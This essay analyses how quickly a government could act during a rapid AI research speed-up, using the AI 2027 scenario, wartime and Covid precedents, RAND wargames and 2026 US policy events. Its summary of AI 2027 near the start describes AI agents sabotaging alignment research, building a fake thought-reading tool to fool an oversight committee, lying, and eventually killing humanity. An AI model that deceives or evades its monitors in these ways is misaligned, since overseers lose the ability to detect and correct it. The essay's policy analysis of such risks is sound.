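Suppose the government needs control by September 1, 2027, before Agent-4 takes over most of the research. If its measures take six months to work, it has to start by March 1, when AI is multiplying research speed by about 4. If they take a year, it has to start by September 2026, when AI is speeding up research so little that most officials in the story would see no reason to act. By August 2027, when those officials do see a reason, only measures that take a month or less would work in time.

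Each measure has its own deadline. OpenBrain's defenses had to be ready by February 2027 to keep China from getting Agent-2's weights. A year-long security upgrade would have had to begin in February 2026, when the multiplier was about 1.5. Two-month clearances would have had to begin in January 2027 to be in place when OpenBrain developed Agent-3. Real lead times range from days for a government order to years for a secure building, so a government that acts in time to stop a training run could still be far too late to protect the resulting model.

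A faster explosion does not shorten these lead times. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead. Its committee met about a Covid vaccine almost a month after the vaccine's maker announced its trial results. If a government had to give the same notice before a hearing on AI, about two years of algorithmic progress would happen in those 15 days at a multiplier of 50.

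### What the government can still do after October

The October committee includes company leaders and several government employees. It can end all use of Agent-4 inside OpenBrain, which is more power than the government has had before. But the White House backs down from replacing the chief executive when employees protest. Officials also depend on the company for information, and the company itself is losing track of what is going on.

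By then, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, and its human researchers can barely follow the work. Agent-4 runs the company's cybersecurity, and the older, much less capable Agent-3 checks its code. Researchers have circumstantial evidence that Agent-4 is sabotaging work on alignment, the effort to give AI the goals its developers intend. DeepCent is only two months behind, so a pause could end the United States' lead.

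The story's two endings split at the committee's vote on whether to keep using Agent-4. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down and investigate in the other. Two members changing sides would be enough to reverse either result.

If the committee continues, it keeps its formal authority but soon has no reliable information to act on. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests. By November, Agent-5 knows what evidence would make the committee stop and makes sure that none appears. It builds a fake tool for reading its own thoughts, which works in every test but reports that the thoughts are harmless. The committee gives it more freedom, and the president turns down a Chinese offer to pause. In December humans could probably still switch it off if they tried, but AI 2027 describes this as the last month in which people had any plausible chance of control.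 By mid-2028 officials still approve the major decisions but almost always accept the AI's advice, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone.

If the committee slows down, OpenBrain cuts the private link between copies of Agent-4, so they have to write to each other in English. It also brings in several dozen outside experts, which gives it about five times the expertise it had before. The experts question isolated copies from different weeks, catch them in contradictory lies and shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, still has the wrong goals, but people can follow its reasoning. Safer-1 speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, so OpenBrain makes 50 fewer months of algorithmic progress for each month it uses Safer-1 instead.

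The government makes up for that loss with computing power. In November the president uses the Defense Production Act to close the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. This takes only weeks because the companies' leaders cooperate. They accept token payments, file no lawsuits and get a role in running the merged project. If they had gone to court, the government might well have acted too late.

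OpenBrain now understands its AI again, but only for a few months. By April 2028 the company has a superintelligence, and AI has written most of the tests and safety arguments that people use to judge it. The researchers cannot keep up and know they would discover a mistake too late. This time the AI has the intended goals, so people survive, although a small group controls the AI.

Both endings of *AI 2027* have the same start date, so it is a poor argument that timing alone decides the outcome. An earlier start would mainly have given the committee more freedom to choose. The case for continuing rested on China being two months behind, and China was that close partly because it had stolen Agent-2 in February. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, published in August 2026, Lifland says he and his co-authors tried to write a slowdown that would succeed even if alignment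 took longer than two or three months, but could not find a realistic way for the United States and China to allow that much time. He says the world "barely got by" in the published version.

### How far to trust the multipliers

The multipliers are guesses, and AI 2027 calls its forecast for 2027 much less grounded than its forecast for 2025 and 2026. In its 2027, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outdoing people at everything. It says this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, so it could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. A government that needs six months to prepare could wait for the slow version to begin and still have years to act, but it would have to start before the fast version began.

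The multipliers also leave out computing power, which *AI 2027* treats as the source of about half of AI progress and which keeps growing at its usual rate. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress only about five times faster. Similarly, 4x algorithmic progress is about 2.5x overall, and 50x is about 25x. A three-month delay would then lose between seven and eight months of overall progress at 2.5x, and a little over six years at 25x.

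A shortage of chips could limit how much research speeds up. Even in the story, where Agent-4's copies do a year's worth of thinking every week, research as a whole goes only about 50 times faster because experiments have to wait for computing power. If this bottleneck had held the multiplier at 10 from June onward, AI research would have made 55 months of progress during the delay from February to October, half as much as it would have made without that limit.

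Researchers may also run out of improvements to find. In the paper's example, human researchers would reach the limits of an approach after five to ten years. At a multiplier of 50, AI would reach them in about five to ten weeks, and the rest of a three-month delay would add very little progress. The 12.5 years in the table is therefore an upper estimate. This limit would not help a late government much, because the company would already have made the available improvements.

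### What the authors think now

By summer 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, judged that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. It had lowered its estimates of how much AI was helping researchers when the scenario began. Unlike in the scenario's mid-2026, China had not merged its AI companies into one project. The group also added to its model the time it takes to train a new AI after finding a better algorithm, a change that makes very fast explosions less likely.

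The AI Futures Project's forecasts now center on the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland told AXRP that his median for the time from automated coder to superintelligence was two years, with about a 20% chance that it would take more than ten. He recorded the interview well before it came out, and by November the group had moved its forecasts earlier. The group therefore expects the explosion to start soon, but Lifland's estimate has it unfolding more slowly than the scenario does.

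That extra time would help a government a lot. In the story, the step from a superhuman coder to superintelligence takes nine months, so a measure that takes six months to set up uses two-thirds of that time. If the step takes two years, the same measure uses a quarter. If it takes ten years, officials could watch the first effects, argue about them and still put a measure in place before superintelligence arrives. These forecasts assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't account for any government slowdown.

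It is also hard to tell how much AI is already speeding up research. The AI Futures Project's summer update collected several estimates, most of them for coding. METR had measured speed-ups of 1.04x to 1.2x, but thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to join its study. Anthropic employees asked for their impressions in April gave an average of 4x, which is probably too high. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, privately estimated 1.7x for AI research in general. Kokotajlo settled on 2x for coding.

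His simplest forecast starts from that number. He assumes that the gain above 1x doubles every five months and that the automated coder arrives when coding is 20 times faster. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months from summer 2026, so the automated coder arrives in spring 2028. Starting from the Anthropic employees' 4x instead gives summer 2027, and starting from METR's 1.2x gives spring 2029. Disagreement about how useful AI is today therefore moves the date by almost two years.

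The group's full model can be even more sensitive. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing one of the full model's 33 parameters could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters. The AI Futures Project has since added forecasts based on coding speed and company revenue to its original method, which used the length of tasks that AI can complete. All three methods gave similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, but the same people chose the inputs for all of them and admit they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views.

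Lifland and his colleagues inferred an overall speed-up of 1.7x from METR's October assessment of Anthropic. If algorithms still account for half of progress, that corresponds to a multiplier of roughly 2.4 on algorithmic progress, close to OpenBrain's at the end of 2026. At that speed, about seven months' worth of algorithmic progress happens during a three-month delay. Delay therefore still did fairly little harm in late 2026, although a government that needed two years to build secure facilities might already have been late.

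### If institutions set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that advanced AI will transform society, and they want more evidence on whether AI can repeatedly improve itself. But they argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit AI's effects more than progress in capabilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor made a related case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they call normal technologies even though both changed almost everything.

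If they are right, the amount of algorithmic progress made during a delay matters much less than it seems to. Twelve years of progress in three months would give one company a far better model, but hospitals, armies and ministries would still have to test it, buy it, retrain their staff and change their rules. A government that started three months late would face a society that had changed about as much as it normally does in three months, and it could correct most of its mistakes as it went along.

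*AI 2027* assumes much faster adoption. Within weeks of Agent-5's arrival, cabinet officials and military leaders talk to it for hours a day, and within months it is a trusted adviser to most of the senior government. Kapoor and his co-authors would probably find this the hardest part of the story to believe, and with good reason. Governments usually take years to adopt new software, and even in the story, new medicines move slowly through the FDA.

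Their argument is weaker for what happens inside an AI company. Everything that makes October 2027 dangerous in the scenario happens at OpenBrain, which has already reorganized itself around its models. Real AI companies also seem to adopt their own models quickly. Anthropic, for example, relies on Claude to write most of its code. A spy who steals the weights need not wait for hospitals or ministries to change. For these dangers, only a small number of people have to change how they work, and many of them are eager to do so.

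MacAskill and Moorhouse also think institutions are slow, but they see this as a danger. They quote Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban Missile Crisis negotiations and later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been different and much riskier. Slow institutions delay the harm AI can do through them, but they also delay the government's response. If the military takes ten years to adopt a new kind of AI and the government takes two to build a secure laboratory, the government can start after the explosion and still be in time to prevent harm that depends on military adoption, but not harm that needs only a company's own servers and staff.

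Supporters of the slow-change view still want the government to take some steps early. Kapoor (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, backs independent audits, a government able to track AI progress, and a ban on unmonitored AI self-improvement. Officials would need the audits and tracking in place before research sped up much, because they might otherwise miss the companies' most important advances. On this view, it matters more when the government starts watching closely than when it takes charge.

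## How fast can a government act?

A government has to notice a problem and decide what to do about it before it can hire people and put up buildings. The United States took more than two years to go from Einstein's warning about atomic bombs to a serious effort to build one, and another three and a half years to test one. In 2020, once officials took Covid seriously, they acted within weeks, and the country had a vaccine before the end of the year. An intelligence explosion as fast as the one in *AI 2027* would leave less time than either of those efforts took, and bringing experts into government under current rules would take up much of it.

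### The slow start of the Manhattan Project

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Leo Szilard, the physicist behind the letter, gave it to Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew the president. Roosevelt didn't meet Sachs for more than two months, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. He then set up a committee to study uranium. At its first meeting, an Army officer named Adamson suspected the physicists, several of them immigrants, of seeking public money for private research. He told them that morale, not weapons, wins wars, and offered them $6,000 to buy graphite, according to TheArticle's *How the Allies got the bomb first*. Officials later kept foreign-born scientists, including those who had raised the alarm, off the committees for security reasons.

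For more than a year the work produced mainly reports. By early 1941 the committee thought a bomb was possible in theory but unlikely any time soon, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *A bomb without Einstein?* (2014). Britain's MAUD committee had meanwhile concluded that a bomb would be much easier to build than the Americans believed. The British sent the physicist Mark Oliphant to make sure Washington understood this. He won over Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, and Bush took the work away from the American committee. The serious effort began in December 1941, 28 months after Einstein's letter, and the first test came 43 months later, in July 1945.

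In February 1944, in notes for a *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, Szilard wrote that the United States had been far ahead of other countries in 1939 and had presumably lost its lead since then. He blamed the administrators, who he thought had crippled the work from the start by their attitude toward the scientists.

Wellerstein supports part of this complaint. He thinks the United States would probably not have had a bomb by the summer of 1945 if the program had stayed as it was in early 1941. But a technical finding from abroad got the program moving. More money in 1940 would have sped up the graphite experiments, but officials would probably still have thought a bomb was far off until somebody showed them otherwise. Wellerstein doubts that the letter made much difference, whereas the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History calls it vital. He also warns that nobody can know what would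 have followed if one past event had been different, so any figure for the time lost is a guess.

But if Szilard was right that better management would have saved a year, the United States would have tested a bomb in July 1944, with the war in Europe still going on. This would not have stopped a German bomb, because Germany was not close to having one. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), Hitler decided against a crash program in June 1942 because his advisers thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. That same month Arthur Compton, who led the bomb research at the University of Chicago, warned Bush that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) points out that Compton had no intelligence about the German program. He assumed that the Germans knew as much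 as the Americans did and had started earlier.

Wellerstein sees some indications that Roosevelt might have used an atomic bomb on Germany if he had had one in early 1945. An earlier start on the bomb could therefore have shortened the war in Europe, destroyed a German city, or both. It would also have brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner.

Once the Manhattan Project was running at full speed, evidence that Germany was far behind did little to slow it. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German program was making no significant progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied that he could not accept this as final while a German bomb remained a real possibility. Allied investigators reached the same conclusion in November 1944, but Groves was not fully convinced until Germany had collapsed. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left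 Los Alamos because of these findings. Security agencies that take over AI development because they fear a rival may find it similarly hard to slow down if the rival turns out to be far behind.

The United States had time for a slow start because physics research did not speed up while officials hesitated. Its pace depended on people doing the experiments, whereas in an intelligence explosion AI would do them.

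### Covid: late but fast

The US response to Covid is a better example of speed. Health officials confirmed the first American case in January 2020, but the federal government did little for weeks. President Trump declared a national emergency on March 13 and signed a $2.2 trillion aid law two weeks later. In May the government launched Operation Warp Speed, which helped pay for vaccines and bought doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work. The Food and Drug Administration authorized the first one on December 11, about seven months later.

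Most of the quick steps used institutions or knowledge that the country already had. The Treasury knew how to send people checks. Scientists had studied coronaviruses and messenger RNA for years, so Moderna could design its vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published. Testing went much worse. The first test kits from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were faulty, and the country lost weeks in February when it had few other ways of tracking the virus.

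The Covid response suggests that a government could quickly give an AI company money, forbid it to release a model, or order a cloud provider to cut off a customer. It could not quickly produce inspectors who can judge whether a model is safe, or officials who can run a training project. The parts of the Covid response that went well depended on years of earlier work, much of it done for other reasons.

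Covid was also much harder to miss than a speed-up inside a few AI companies would be. Hospitals filled up, and the virus spread in other countries first, so Americans could see what was coming.

### Is the atomic bomb the right comparison?

American officials already compare AI development to the Manhattan Project. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar program to develop advanced AI, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, September 2026) argues that such comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. Gibbons thinks analysts have paid too little attention to three parts of the analogy: who has command, what safety means, and the idea of a Manhattan Project itself.

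An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, and the head of an AI company can make a similarly personal decision to release a model. Gibbons thinks the analogy is a useful warning against giving one person so much responsibility, but it has limits. A nuclear strike kills people directly, within half an hour or so, while a released model does its harm later and indirectly, through many people who decide to misuse it. A government that thinks of AI as a bomb may therefore guard the decision to release a model carefully and pay too little attention to what happens afterwards.

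Gibbons wants to create "space and time" for the US government to deal with threats from AI. A crash program works against that goal if it brings dangerous capabilities forward faster than it prepares officials for them. It might help if the government used its control to pause, but the wartime project is a poor model for that because it was meant to finish as soon as possible.

The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, objects to the analogy for a different reason. Private money and debt fund the AI race, whereas the government paid for the bomb. If a president stopped frontier AI development now, the stock market might crash, which would not have happened if Roosevelt had shut down the Manhattan Project.

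This difference makes some government actions faster and others slower. The companies already have the researchers, chips and data centers, so a government that wanted to speed up AI development would not have to spend three years building factories as Groves did. A government that wanted to stop it would put an enormous amount of investors' money at risk, and they would object immediately. The bomb project is therefore weak evidence about how long a government would need to take control of AI, but better evidence about how long experts can know something important before officials act on it.

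### Hiring, clearances and secure buildings

*Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 study from the Institute for Law & AI, examined how the US government could bring in outside AI experts during a crisis. It considered seven possible crises, including a hostile state using a model for cyberattacks and an AI agent escaping its limits and spreading across networks. It concluded that the government would need help within days or weeks. The fast routes for hiring these experts routinely take three to six months.

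Each of the three routes the study examined closely has a serious gap. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets an agency borrow someone and share the cost of their salary with their employer, but it excludes for-profit companies, where much of the expertise is. Agencies can appoint people from companies as experts or consultants, but these appointees may not do work that regular employees already do. The third route, Schedule A, allows a wider range of work but doesn't allow cost sharing, so a well-paid researcher may have to take a large pay cut.

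A new recruit may also need a security clearance. A Secret clearance usually takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence usually takes six months to more than a year. If an agency started on a Top Secret clearance only after hiring someone, it could need nine months to a year and a half, or longer, to get that person to work. Even nine months is more than twice the four months that Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation has between the superhuman coder and an AI that matches the best human researchers.

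Many experts would never enter government service. Many of these jobs would require clearances that only US citizens can get, and a significant share of America's AI experts are not citizens. Past drug use could rule out others. People who own shares in an AI company may have to sell them to avoid a conflict of interest, which is a lot to ask for a few months' service. Companies may also be unwilling to lend their staff during a crisis, when they need them most. The government could end up excluding some of the people who understand the problem best, as the uranium committee did in 1940.

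The Institute for Law & AI proposes six remedies:

- Agencies would list the AI security experts they already employ and what clearances they hold.
- The government would create a national AI reserve corps of experts with clearances, who would train together and could start work at short notice.
- Agencies would put crisis clauses into contracts with outside organizations and pay some experts to stay on call.
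- Congress or the government's personnel office would create a new hiring route for AI security experts, or Congress would open the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to companies.
- Agencies would speed up clearances by running checks at the same time, accepting each other's decisions and making more use of interim clearances.
- Congress would fund recruiters who know enough about AI to judge candidates.

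The authors think only the reserve corps might be enough by itself. Vetting would take just as long, but it would happen before a crisis. However, the experts with the most current knowledge work at frontier companies, so in a crisis at one of them, the most useful reservists might have to investigate their own employer. Larger contracts take so long to set up that agencies would need to start well before a crisis.

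Agencies can speed up clearances by accepting each other's decisions, but this can also let one agency's mistakes compromise another's security. In the Manhattan Project, the Americans relied on British vetting of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked at Los Alamos and gave the design of the bomb to the Soviet Union.

Buildings are slower still, since developers have to plan SL5 facilities years ahead. Wartime governments can sometimes build faster. The Army chose the Los Alamos site in November 1942, and scientists were working there by the next spring. But Los Alamos needed laboratories and housing, while an AI data center needs a vast supply of chips and the electricity to run them. A government in a hurry would probably have to protect existing data centers as well as it could. Within days, it could post guards and cut the number of people with access to the weights, but it could not replace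 insecure hardware or redesign a building that quickly.

The table compares these lead times with a research speed-up of 10x.

| Step | Time | Algorithmic progress in that time at 10x |
|---|---|---|
| From the Covid emergency declaration to the $2.2 trillion aid law | 2 weeks | About 5 months |
| Hiring an outside expert by a fast route | 3 to 6 months | 2.5 to 5 years |
| Getting a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence | 6 months to over a year | 5 to more than 10 years |
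| From the launch of Operation Warp Speed to the first authorized vaccine | 7 months | Nearly 6 years |
| From Einstein's letter to a serious bomb program | 28 months | About 23 years |
| From a serious bomb program to the first test | 43 months | About 36 years |

The last two rows show only that a fast explosion would probably be over before a government on that schedule had finished. They are not forecasts, because the multiplier would not stay at 10 for years.

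### What players do when time is short

RAND has been running exercises on how US officials might respond to sudden advances in AI. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 hours of play. He says the aim is preparedness rather than prediction.

Each of these "Day After AGI" exercises takes two hours and requires no preparation from the players. Ten to sixteen people usually act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the group of senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. Players hear a briefing, discuss options drawn up by their imaginary staff, and recommend what the president should do. The facilitator then describes how the situation has changed, usually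 for the worse, and the players repeat the process. RAND's analysts search the notes for the judgments that players' decisions depended on, and for plans or abilities the players wished they had.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario about a race to AGI. Players first learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has passed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for government support.

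Players had to decide whether to believe either claim without a good way to check. Their recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they took AGI to mean. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would require skipping the government's usual procedures. Some players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favored speeding up American AI or holding back China's. Players who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

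So players with the same briefing could disagree about whether to act within days or go through normal channels. In a real crisis, a president who trusted a confident but mistaken forecast could skip legal review or consultation with Congress when there was time for both. If the forecast instead underestimated the speed of the explosion, officials would still be following procedure while it went ahead. The government would therefore benefit from being able to test a company's claims itself, as the players said they wanted.

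In the Robot Insurgency scenario, knowing who was responsible mattered more than knowing how much time was left. A cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones and robots and disrupts water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried it out and are spreading around the world. In four runs of the scenario, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, 2025) found that players wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed. They could hardly both prepare for a conflict with China over Taiwan, as they would if China were responsible, and get China's help to lock down networks, as they would need to if a rogue AI were.

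They did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers the attackers might have taken over. But they did not know which systems were most vulnerable, or whether the government could shut down particular ones without shutting down everything. Even a decisive committee would have lost time finding out what it could order. Many thought that by the second turn it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively.

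RAND has used the same format for other dangers, including in a scenario called Cyber Surprise. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants about the accidental release of a virus that AI had helped design.

### Slow governments in *Intelligence Rising*

The RAND exercises start players in a crisis, while *Intelligence Rising*, a longer game, takes them through the years leading up to one. Players act as governments and AI companies, such as the United States, China, Google or Tencent, in a race to build AI that would transform the world. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games, with almost 200 hours of play, held between September 2020 and July 2024.

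The facilitators found that government policy in the games was usually slow and reactive. Governments kept dealing with the effects of the last generation of AI while companies were building the next one. The facilitators expect the same in reality unless governments regulate the pace of progress or invest in anticipating it. American elections made it harder to follow a long-term plan. Companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often prioritized it less in private.

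Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events. Cooperation was difficult and usually happened only when a government imposed it, by nationalizing companies or partnering with them. Players found partnerships easier in the United States and full nationalization easier in China. Participants in the IAPS workshop also thought cooperative arrangements were the most likely in the United States.

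The three lead facilitators reported these findings from memory. A separate expert questioned them in a structured way, which helps, but nobody counted how many months each government took to respond. The game is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and its rules assume a race, so players could be expected to race. The governments' slowness is more interesting, because the players knew what the game was about, while real officials would have many other things to think about.

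### How much can role-play show about real officials?

Exercises are good at exposing missing plans. If experienced people cannot say who has the authority to disconnect a data center, there is a fair chance the real government could not either. The evidence of a gap is stronger when several groups ask for the same thing. In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, for example, players wanted a more precise way to shut down compromised machines and a channel for talking to China about rogue AI.

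The exercises are much weaker evidence of what officials would choose. Smith and colleagues had 50 players across the four runs. Only 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group consisted entirely of officials, while another had one among twelve players. RAND chose many of the players because they knew about AI or had shown an interest in it, so the exercises probably make the government look more alert than it is. The role-play was also light, and players did not have to follow the views of anyone who had held the job. In *Intelligence Rising*, even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other, which makes such games less useful for predicting what a particular president would do.

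The exercises also leave out most of what makes governments slow. A player can recommend taking over a company in ten minutes without facing a lawsuit, a budget vote, a staff that threatens to resign or a six-month wait for a clearance. The scenario begins when someone briefs the president's advisers, so the players don't have to notice what is happening on their own. In the real cases, noticing took much of the time. Roosevelt's uranium committee met for well over a year without believing that a bomb was close.

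RAND designed the exercises on the assumption that US policy toward AGI would develop mainly through crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain for the government to legislate for them all in advance. This is a reasonable guess, with some support from the history of the atomic bomb and Covid, but the exercises cannot confirm it because they all start with a crisis.

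## What has moved Washington to act so far?

By December 2026 the US government could test frontier models, including some before release, if their developers agreed. Six companies had also promised the White House to check their own safety work. The government still had no general power to stop a training run, and no government-led project in the strict sense was publicly known. Three developments in 2026 led to these steps: a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, a Claude model with unusual hacking ability, and a series of safety failures at AI companies. Analysts had long expected hacking to alarm officials, but none of the forecasts described earlier gave much weight to a contract dispute.

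### Before 2026

General concern about what powerful models might soon do led President Biden to issue a binding reporting order in 2023, which President Trump revoked on his first day in office. Weeks later, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would be won "by building", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Over the next two years, Washington did not replace the order with another binding duty to report.

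Rivalry with China led to the first official call for a government project. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which can only advise Congress, recommended a program to build AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project. It wanted Congress to allow multiyear contracts with AI companies, cloud providers and data-center firms, and it wanted the Defense Department to give AI top priority in national defense orders. Congress has not publicly created such a program.

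### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes their working relationship with Anthropic as good until late 2025. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let defense customers use Claude for offensive hacking and for analyzing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines attack people without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

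In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put a similar clause into every AI contract. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI could do. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

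Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If Amodei refused, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might expose the military to spying or sabotage. Or it might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats seem contradictory, since one company could hardly be both a danger to the military and essential to it.

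Amodei refused on February 26. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the label and told defense contractors to stop all business with the company, including work unrelated to the military. The Pentagon formally notified Anthropic of the label in early March, canceled its contracts with the company and began to remove Claude from its systems.

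The label was binding, but it gave the government no say in what Anthropic trained. It was also narrower than Hegseth had announced. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, Justice Department lawyers told the court in California that the label would not stop contractors from using Claude for work outside the Pentagon or as a tool to write software for a military system.

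On March 9 Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and had not given the company a proper chance to respond beforehand. By then the government's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Lin also noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after blacklisting it.

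The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled the other way on September 25. It found, two to one, that the Pentagon had enough evidence to think Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers.

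The Pentagon lost under one law and won under the other. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

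The Pentagon does have a serious argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writes for the America First Policy Institute that the military cannot plan properly if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. This is a good reason to buy from another company, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a much weaker reason to cut a company off from customers who have nothing to do with the military.

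The Pentagon got the terms it wanted from other companies. Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified work for any lawful purpose, and OpenAI and xAI had accepted the same terms earlier in the year, according to *Government control of AI has begun*, an issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). These deals let the military use the models more freely, but they are not known to give it any control over how the companies develop them.

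### The response to Claude Mythos Preview

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other parts of the government wanted Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, which could find software flaws very quickly. Anthropic had kept it from the public for safety reasons. Around the end of April 2026, the White House asked the company not to give more customers access. Transformer, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that officials were apparently worried that the model's hacking abilities would reach the wrong people, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both more customers and the government.

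The White House had no legal authority to block the model and no fixed threshold for when to do so. Anthropic could have refused, but refusing would have further damaged its relations with a government that had blacklisted it two months before. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime." Meanwhile, officials were drafting guidance to let agencies use Mythos despite the supply-chain label, and staff at the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American ones, were testing the model.

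By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos's hacking ability, and Axios reported that the White House was considering an order to vet all new models before release. Some officials wanted a formal review, while others wanted the government to see models first but have no power to hold them back. The Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. People at the leading companies told Axios that they were cooperating and saw a partnership with the government as a way to avoid harsher measures.

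The order took another month. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House was ready to sign a nearly identical draft in late May and had invited top AI executives, but abruptly postponed the signing. The draft would have let the government have a model for up to 90 days before other trusted partners received it, while some industry officials wanted 14 days. The version Trump signed on June 2 allows up to 30 days (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

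The official text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary process:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking ability.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
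4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that companies running critical infrastructure can repair their systems first.

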